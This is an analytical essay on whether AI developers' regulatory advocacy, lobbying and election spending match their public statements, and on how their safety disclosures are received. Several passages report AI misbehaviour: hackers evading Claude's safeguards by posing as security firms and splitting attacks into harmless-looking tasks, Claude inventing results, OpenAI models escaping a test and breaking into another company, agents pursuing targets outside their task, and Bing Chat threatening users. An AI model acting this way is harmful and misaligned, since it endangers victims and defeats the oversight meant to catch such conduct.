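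Amodei sent the second letter to Newsom on 21 August, the same day OpenAI declared its opposition. He wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said publicly that this was not an endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Critics argue that Anthropic should have supported the amended bill because it had won most of the changes it wanted. They have a point, since "support if amended" suggests that amendments will bring support. But Anthropic had not received everything it asked for, and its letter still contradicted opponents who said the bill would devastate the industry.

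Anthropic may have changed its mind because good tests were hard to write in 2024. That does not explain why Amodei was confident enough to recommend compulsory standards in 2023, when the science was even less developed. He had described a federal system, and a state agency might have done the job worse, which explains part of the change. Self-interest is another plausible reason, since the amendments reduced Anthropic's exposure to lawsuits.

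### The moratorium, SB 53 and RAISE

Anthropic's record on the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws is more consistent. Amodei opposed it in a newspaper article in June 2025, and Reed Albergotti reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that the moratorium would have blocked state action without putting anything in its place.

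Anthropic gave the same reason for endorsing SB 53 in September 2025, saying that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Amodei added that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller firms. SB 53 was also easy for Anthropic to support because the company already published the kind of safety policy the law required.

New York's RAISE Act caused a public dispute in June 2025, when Clark wrote that the bill appeared to allow multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, replied that this was misleading. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and courts normally reserved maximum fines for severe violations.

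Bores was right about the threshold. A company that spends $100 million on training may be smaller than Google, but few readers would understand "smaller companies" that way. Critics call Clark's statement a lie, which would mean he knew it was false. He may instead have misread the bill or used the phrase loosely.

Anthropic welcomed the law after New York's governor signed a revised version in December 2025. The revision cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, so the company was responding to a different bill. That explains its later support, but not Clark's mistake about who the original bill covered.

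Anthropic's public position then became stricter. In July 2026, the company said it had supported several states' transparency laws but that transparency alone was now insufficient because models were advancing so quickly. Advances in AI could explain this change and OpenAI's in the same year, but not why both companies asked for less regulation in 2025 than in 2023. Political conditions fit both shifts better, because Washington became hostile to AI rules in 2025 and voters became hostile to AI in 2026.

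### What critics say happened in private

Time reported in April 2024 that AI companies which called for regulation at public hearings often favoured permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings with congressional offices. Its sources were several unnamed people who had attended or knew about the meetings.

Critics have made more specific charges against Anthropic. The evidence for them is uneven, though the company's July 2024 letter and Clark's posts about RAISE are public. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI risk campaign group, publicly accused Anthropic of proposing amendments to SB 1047 that would have sent the bill back through more committees, each of which could have killed it. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and remove approaches that could not adapt to a fast-changing technology.

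Other charges rest on people whom the critics do not name:

- European officials and staff of non-profit groups say Anthropic privately opposed making safety policies like its own compulsory.
- In December 2024 Clark allegedly urged a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, to override state AI laws.
- Anthropic's leaders allegedly tried to persuade employees that state regulation would be terrible, and softened their opposition to SB 1047 only after staff objected.

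Readers can't tell how many unnamed sources there were, what they saw firsthand, or whether they wanted a stricter law than Anthropic did. The sources may still be telling the truth, since employees and officials can lose their jobs or access by speaking openly. The critics also report that someone warned Anthropic's board in May 2025 about a possible plan to weaken the EU's code of practice. The warning doesn't establish that the plan existed, and Anthropic later signed the code.

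The alleged conversation with Obernolte would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's public position. Amodei said in October 2025 that the company had long preferred a uniform federal approach. It is unclear from the published allegation whether Clark asked Congress to replace state laws with a strong federal one, which would be largely consistent with that preference, or to remove them without a replacement, which Amodei later opposed.

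According to critics, Anthropic's policy staff have told doubtful colleagues that outsiders don't see all the politics or the work done behind the scenes. That may be true, but outsiders can't check that work and have to take the company's word for it.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's and Meta's lobbying differed less from their public statements because they had promised less. Google registered an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 1047, and Meta registered concerns. Both favoured federal law that would override state AI rules. Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused.

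In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for licensing the most capable models, as OpenAI did. Microsoft has since left some of its opposition to regulation to trade groups such as Tech:NYC, which also represents Google, Meta and Amazon and opposed the RAISE Act. A company can avoid publicly contradicting itself by letting a trade association argue for it, so a fair comparison has to include the groups a company belongs to.

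### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees brought the dispute into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Its main backers were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wanted stricter safeguards and received money from Anthropic and Amodei.

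The spending and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before the final two races were called. The figures for Bores's congressional primary come from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
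| Spending on the Bores primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Stan also cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference comes from state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

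OpenAI's public position conflicted most sharply with its president's political spending in the Bores primary. In June 2026, OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act while a group funded by Brockman, its president, was trying to defeat Bores, who co-wrote the law. OpenAI denied any affiliation with the group. But when reporters asked Altman about political money that month, he said "we have to be able to fight back" if competitors used it to gang up on OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026). He also said he would make no donations himself and would like to see money out of politics.

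Brockman may sincerely have disagreed with his company's policy, and he made his first gift before much of the company's change in position. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to employees' anger after the Bores race. That suggests internal pressure mattered, but it doesn't show that Brockman changed his mind about regulation.

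Leading the Future's advertisements also revealed little about the group's purpose. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy of discussing issues such as jobs and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Public First's side used similar methods. The newspaper found that one of its advertisements praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Voters could not easily have learned from these advertisements what the donors wanted.

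Anthropic's money matched its policy more closely, though its description of the money changed. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February, it said the gift would support public education and AI safeguards but did not mention a ban on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group backing candidates, and Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) noted its ties to two super PACs. Anthropic included the ban in its July announcement of the second gift and said it applied to both gifts. The ban may have applied from the start, and the original gift agreement would show whether it did.

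Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, Sledge reports. If Brockman's donations count against OpenAI, Amodei's should count as part of Anthropic's political activity. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds together more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors. That total is useful for measuring the industry's political weight, but it doesn't show that the donors funded opposing campaigns.

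Political spending did not reliably bring candidates into agreement with the funders. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, ended up favouring state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The table lists evidence that would make each explanation more likely.

| Apparent reversal | Insincerity | Changed beliefs | Different bill or setting |
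|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wants licences in 2023 but not in 2025 | Plans from 2023 to oppose any real licensing bill | Internal doubts about licensing that predate the 2024 election | Advice to adopt the new administration's priorities |
| OpenAI resists SB 53, then asks to strengthen it | Private requests to weaken the rules it proposed | Safety staff's analysis of what SB 53 had missed | Support that fades when voters lose interest |
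| Anthropic backs compulsory standards in 2023 but not in SB 1047 | Efforts to kill the bill after winning amendments | Records showing that its own tests were too unreliable to enforce | Support in 2024 for similar federal standards |
| Anthropic criticises RAISE, then welcomes it | Private opposition to the revised bill too | Internal reassessment of the original bill's risks | Drafts tying its support to lower fines |

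Much of this evidence is private. American lobbying reports list bills and payments, but they generally don't include the amendments a company requested or the arguments it made. Legislators and their staff often have that material and can compare it with what the company says in public. Outsiders usually need a leak or a records request. Time obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act through a records request.

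## Does policy advocacy make a company's safety findings less believable?

When a company campaigns for a law, people may stop believing its research on the danger the law addresses. Leicht made this argument about Anthropic in *Anthropic Against Itself* in late 2025. The company had just drawn public criticism for its support for SB 53, a speech by Jack Clark about transparency, and a report on hackers who had used its Claude models for espionage. Leicht thought well-meaning people had made each decision on its merits, and he blamed the trouble on the number of roles the company was trying to play.

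### Leicht's argument step by step

Many safety advocates expect politicians to act on AI only after a warning shot, meaning a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Somebody has to recognise the event and explain what nearly happened, and Leicht thinks few organisations besides frontier developers can do this. A developer can see how people use its models, and as a member of the industry it has some reason not to raise false alarms. But a warning shot changes policy only if the company's opponents believe its account, and Leicht thinks that in a polarised debate the evidence has to be beyond reproach.

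He thinks advocacy makes this harder because opponents know that the company's most worrying findings help its case for regulation. They may discount those findings even if every one is accurate, since a company can mislead by choosing which results to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result by accident. The chance of at least one alarming result is 88%. If the company publishes all 20 results, readers can see that one or two alarming ones are about what chance would produce. If it publishes only the worst, they can't tell the harmless model from a dangerous one. A company whose findings are discounted is then tempted to look for more alarming ones, which gives its opponents better grounds for suspicion.

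Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration adds to the problem. Leicht calls the company a political renegade and thinks this lets opponents dismiss its findings as partisan. Acting as a scientist in one meeting and a campaigner in the next wouldn't solve this, and Leicht considers that approach ruinous.

Leicht concludes that a frontier developer can be a neutral authority, a policy advocate or a political renegade, but no longer all three. He thinks Anthropic should remain a neutral authority, because other groups can lobby but hardly any can supply the same information. He advises it to withdraw from some of its political positioning, stay closer to the rest of the industry on political funding, and avoid becoming the main donor to any campaign group. He also suggests that it might copy the "plausible deniability" of Greg Brockman's donations, which came from an executive and not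 from OpenAI. This suggestion fits badly with his view that motives should be clear, and it would protect the company only until reporters linked the donations to it, as they did with Brockman's donations and OpenAI.

If Leicht's argument is right, critics will use Anthropic's politics to dismiss findings they might otherwise accept. Criticism of the evidence itself doesn't confirm this, because critics could make the same criticism of a company that had never lobbied.

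### Clark's speech and the charge of regulatory capture

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the published version of his speech to an AI conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the light and finds that the shapes in the bedroom really are creatures. He cited Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation. He added that his policy ideas did not depend on whether AI systems were truly self-aware.

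Clark's proposal was milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they knew, including economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misbehaving models for people worried about losing control. But he also said that a crisis would surely come, that it would give politicians cover for more ambitious measures, and that a transparency regime should be in place beforehand. A sympathetic reader could see this as preparation for an emergency, and a suspicious one as a plan to collect frightening facts and use them to win stricter laws. Leicht thought the suspicion was exaggerated, because anyone who believes something is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for regulating it.

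The day after Clark published the speech, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In a later post, Sacks said the real issue was "not research" but Anthropic's agenda to introduce "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

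Leicht's argument predicts this reaction. Sacks objected to what he thought Anthropic wanted, and the posts quoted in these reports do not dispute the test results. The two sides may have disagreed more about the company than about the danger. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a rebuttal of Sacks on the forum LessWrong, notes that the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, attacked people who worry about AI while repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk from AI is real.

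Amodei's reply of 21 October addressed a charge of disloyalty but not one of exaggeration, since it did not mention Clark's speech or defend the evidence behind it. He listed points of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract and Anthropic's praise for the president's AI plan. He also cited a study by a conservative think tank that found Claude less politically biased than most rival models. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude but a weaker one for those that train competing models.

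Clark stressed fear to an audience of AI insiders, and eight days after he published the speech, Amodei stressed agreement to Washington. The statements don't contradict each other, and Anthropic's leaders made both in public. But they show why Leicht worries about a company changing roles between settings, since a reader who saw both might wonder which reflected Anthropic's priorities.

The accusers had interests of their own. 404 Media was critical of Clark's speech, but it thought the complaint about self-serving fear would be more compelling if it came from someone other than Sacks, a venture capitalist with a White House job, or Elon Musk, who joined in and owns a rival AI company.

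### The cyber-espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) came closer to the warning shot Leicht had in mind. The company said it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The hackers broke into a handful of them. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and they divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

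Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Anthropic cited the speed of the requests, which reached several per second, as part of its evidence that no human was directing each step.

The report acknowledged that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. This admission makes the report more believable because it weakens the report both as a warning about autonomous attacks and as an advertisement for Claude. However, a reader could reasonably see a sales pitch in the report's closing argument that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence, and in its mention that Anthropic's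 investigators had used Claude extensively.

The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and said they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had a stake in the argument too.

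Security researchers' objections differed from LeCun's. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported both. The table lists them separately, with what might answer each one.

| Objection | Who raised it | Target | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives defenders no technical traces, such as domain names or file signatures, to look for | Two security specialists writing as djnn and Kostas T | Evidence | Publishing the traces, or confirmation by another security firm |
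| If China is doing so well in AI, its hackers shouldn't need an American model | The researcher known as the Grugq | Evidence for blaming China | The grounds for the attribution |
| Anthropic wants open models regulated out of existence | LeCun | Motive | Little that a report on hackers could contain |

The missing traces would be a fault in a report from any company. The security firm Volexity published a report on suspected Chinese hackers five weeks before Anthropic's, and it included traces that others could check. Volexity also explained that it thought the hackers were using AI because of the pace of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI, which also lobbies, matched hackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques in its October report. Anthropic may have had good reasons to publish less, such as protecting victims. It said it had shared information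 with affected organisations and industry partners, but other readers could not check its findings for themselves.

The Stack's article supports Leicht's claim that mistrust carries over from one statement to the next. It quotes Clark's October speech as a reason to be wary of the November report. It also cites a 2024 claim by Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, that a Claude model could find complex security flaws. An outside researcher, Sean Heelan, pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton's mistake is a much better reason for caution than Clark's speech, because it concerned the accuracy of a technical claim, while the speech shows only how the company talks about AI.

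Murphy's reaction shows that not everyone discounted the report. People who already wanted regulation could see it as the warning they had expected, while opponents could dismiss it as propaganda. Nobody appears to have measured whether either group would have reacted differently if Anthropic had stayed out of the debate over SB 53.

Anthropic has since reported much more misuse. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists the company's September 2026 report under 37 labels for hostile groups, compared with the single group in the November 2025 paper. If the later report is accurate, Anthropic was right that the problem would spread. But the later report also came from Anthropic, so it can't independently confirm what happened in September 2025.

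### Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws. Outsiders could test this claim. Anthropic let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model to repair their own systems and widely used open-source software. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security.

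Sam Altman called Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing". In a podcast interview reported in HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who says they have built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The part about money was unfair because Anthropic was giving credits away, though companies often use free credits to win customers. Altman accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, but he objected that fear could be used to justify keeping AI in a few hands.

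A few weeks later, OpenAI restricted a model of its own. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source familiar with the model told Axios that it was roughly as capable as Mythos. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, and Altman had said that some models would need limits, which makes the restriction look less hypocritical.

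OpenAI's decision is better evidence about the danger than Altman's joke. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make Anthropic's caution look foolish, yet it took a similar precaution when it had a comparable product. The evidence isn't conclusive, because exclusive access may attract customers, which was part of Altman's original complaint.

Independent tests supported Anthropic's main claim. The UK's AI Security Institute had used the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the institute had to find out whether Mythos was a real advance and did not have to judge Anthropic's motives.

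The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

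The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. It also needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an unreleased model. These limits leave it uncertain how dangerous Mythos was in practice, but they give little support to the idea that Anthropic had made up its abilities.

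The institute's later results gave the warning further support. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations.

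LeCun remained dismissive in April. Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes him calling the Mythos drama "BS from self-delusion". He was replying to the security company Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had advertised. Aisle's claim is an objection to the evidence. It could be correct even though the institute's results are also correct, because finding a flaw is only one part of attacking a network.

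LeCun had also changed his wording, suggesting in November that Anthropic was deceiving people and in April that it was deceiving itself. The experiment with the mayoral candidate and the polluted river separated the same two suspicions, dishonesty and bias, and the institute's tests are relevant to both.

### Anthropic's disputes with Washington

When Leicht wrote his essay, Anthropic had not yet lost government contracts over its politics. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the case, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

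The blacklisting supports Leicht's warning that a political renegade would suffer for its position. It is weaker evidence about credibility, because the dispute concerned what the military could do with Claude, not whether Anthropic's safety findings were true. The company's refusal was also a costly signal that it would risk government business over limits on its product, but it did not show that the company's forecasts about AI were accurate.

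The government soon acted on one of those forecasts anyway. By May the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and the Commerce Department was preparing to review new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the administration as moving from sneering at safety concerns to something like mild panic. The administration had evidently changed its view of the danger without becoming friendlier to the company.

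This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Leicht's argument. Officials accepted a warning from a company they disliked, probably because they could use the model themselves and see what it did. His argument is more convincing for findings that outsiders can't check, such as how much of a September 2025 attack Claude carried out.

In June the two sides switched positions. The White House pointed to a security vulnerability in Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic, which critics had accused of exaggerating danger, disputed how serious it was. Officials did not accept the company's reassurance, and the government imposed export controls that forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks.

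They had some reason to be careful. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and its guardrails passed risky questions to a weaker model. Lawfare pointed out that this was safe only if the guardrails worked, because a universal jailbreak would give Fable's users all of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic's reassurance also served its commercial interest, whereas its April warning had cost it some immediate sales, so a careful listener would have believed the warning more readily.

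Dozens of security leaders objected to the crackdown. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said it set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes LeCun comparing the block to banning the printing press. He was defending access to the products of a company he had accused of seeking regulatory capture. This suggests that he supported open access for reasons beyond hostility to Anthropic, though it doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the danger.

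In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic again stood apart as the only frontier developer to decline. Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

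Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence for LeCun's theory that it wants to destroy open competitors. A company with that aim would refuse to sign, but so would one that thought some future open models might need restrictions. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and would gain from the same restrictions, yet they signed. They may have signed sincerely or because it was good politics. A legislator could better judge whether Anthropic wants to shut out open models by looking at what its draft bills require of those models.

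Customers seem to have cared much less than officials about these disputes. Anthropic had become more isolated politically, but its business had not obviously suffered. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and Axios found that business customers were still paying premium prices in the summer.

### Would Anthropic have gained trust by saying less?

The simplest reply to Leicht is that an honest company whose researchers discovered a serious danger would be expected to publish the finding and then ask for a law. Leicht agrees that someone who believed in AI's promise but feared its risks would act much as Anthropic does. If sincere and cynical companies are equally likely to combine research with lobbying, a listener can't use the combination to judge which kind of company this is. The listener should still allow for the company's financial stake, but that stake existed before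 the company hired a lobbyist.

Leicht could answer that audiences don't reason so carefully. That is probably true of partisan opponents, and the reactions of Sacks and LeCun support it. But his argument would then be about public relations, and a company might accept losing some credibility to get a law it thinks necessary.

Silence also has a drawback, since legislators use a large company's support to rebut the claim that a bill would ruin the industry. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that breaking ranks in this way "makes everyone in the industry look selfish". If Anthropic had kept quiet to protect its reputation, legislators would have heard a more united industry and might have mistaken that unity for expert agreement.

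Leicht thinks these endorsements matter less than they used to. He believes that SB 53 would probably have passed without Anthropic, and that future AI laws will come more from political victories than from compromises. If he is right, the company gives up little by withdrawing, but one California bill is not enough to prove either side's case.

Neutrality probably would not win much trust either. Leicht himself says that a change of course would bring very little benefit over the next few years, because nobody would believe it yet. In the experiments on industry funding, people often distrusted company research even when the company was not asking for any law. Some critics also object mainly to Anthropic's business. Albergotti quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried but considers its mission hypocritical because the company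 benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Shapira says that by building AI, Anthropic makes it acceptable for anyone to do so, an objection that less lobbying would not address.

OpenAI also met with suspicion when it disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company, even though the news embarrassed it and revealed a failure of its own security. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, described holes beginning to form in the company's story. The following month OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, as Dupré reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). OpenAI had begun supporting stricter laws by then, so its case doesn't show how people treat a neutral company, but it does show that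 people can be suspicious of an alarming disclosure from a company without Anthropic's political history.

### When the conflict of interest is harder to see

Sacks and LeCun could accuse Anthropic of having an agenda because the company had announced one. Readers may not know to discount advice that sounds neutral but comes from people with a financial stake.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors, argued that legislators should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies that future rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 said that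 several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

These ties don't make the article's argument wrong. People in the field would have recognised some of the founders, though a legislator's aide might not have. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp, and they acknowledge that evidence is indispensable. They object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments can't pass even the rules that would produce better evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. They compare this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' habit of calling for more research to delay regulation.

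They also point out that companies can bias the evidence by saying nothing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Nobody could accuse it of fear-mongering, but researchers learned less than they could have. If legislators discount companies that publish alarming findings but ignore those that publish nothing, they give companies a reason not to publish.

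Safety research can also help a company resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety tests to steer governments towards voluntary standards. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but describe the science of testing as too young to support detailed laws. More research then makes voluntary testing look more respectable, while companies can still cite the field's immaturity as a reason to postpone binding rules. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 comments to the US government and Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, both of which called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent".

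Both claims can be true. A test may be good enough for a company that can revise it next month but not for a law that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge also say they are not calling the safety techniques ineffective. They show how companies can use the research to resist regulation, but not that companies conduct it for that purpose.

The industry's conduct in 2024 fits their account fairly well. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government that August, while much of the industry fought SB 1047. The account fits Anthropic less well after June 2026, when the company asked for compulsory outside testing.

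Sacks thinks Anthropic uses safety research to get more regulation, while Yew and Judge think companies like Anthropic use it to get less. They can't both be right about the same finding, so a legislator has to ask which policy a particular result supports. If a company says its tests are too immature to write into law, the legislator can also ask why they were good enough to justify releasing the model.

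## How were the AI companies' 2026 calls for a slowdown received?

In July, September and November 2026, people who build the most advanced AI models asked governments to help slow the technology down. Many listeners agreed with the request without trusting the people who made it. The companies also announced delays of their own, which should have been better evidence of sincerity than words, but there is little sign that the delays won over any critics.

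### What the companies and their employees asked for

The July request, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from 1,171 employees of frontier developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

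The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the employees wanted the ability to slow AI later, not an immediate slowdown. This let people sign even if they disagreed about how urgent the danger was, and without committing themselves to anything.

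Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face attack a group of AI agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet. He wrote that he had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

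His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

The leaders of the four biggest laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their positions differed. Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead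 hold back new capabilities from the public. A company that followed Musk's version could keep building stronger models for its own use, which was one of Amodei's concerns.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements:

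- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
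- The government could stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions go against a developer's obvious interests.

However, Anthropic had recently asked for less. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the press reported on the draft, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the part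 about state rules. The blogger believes the private draft is a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. But the draft may instead have been a guess at what a Republican Congress would pass, since Democrats won the midterm elections between the draft and the essay. Legislators had two versions from the same company within seven weeks, and they can reasonably ask which one its lobbyists will defend.

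### Officials who suspected a trick

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* noted that he did not say which companies he meant or what hidden aim he suspected. He accepted that AI had risks and said he wanted smart regulation.

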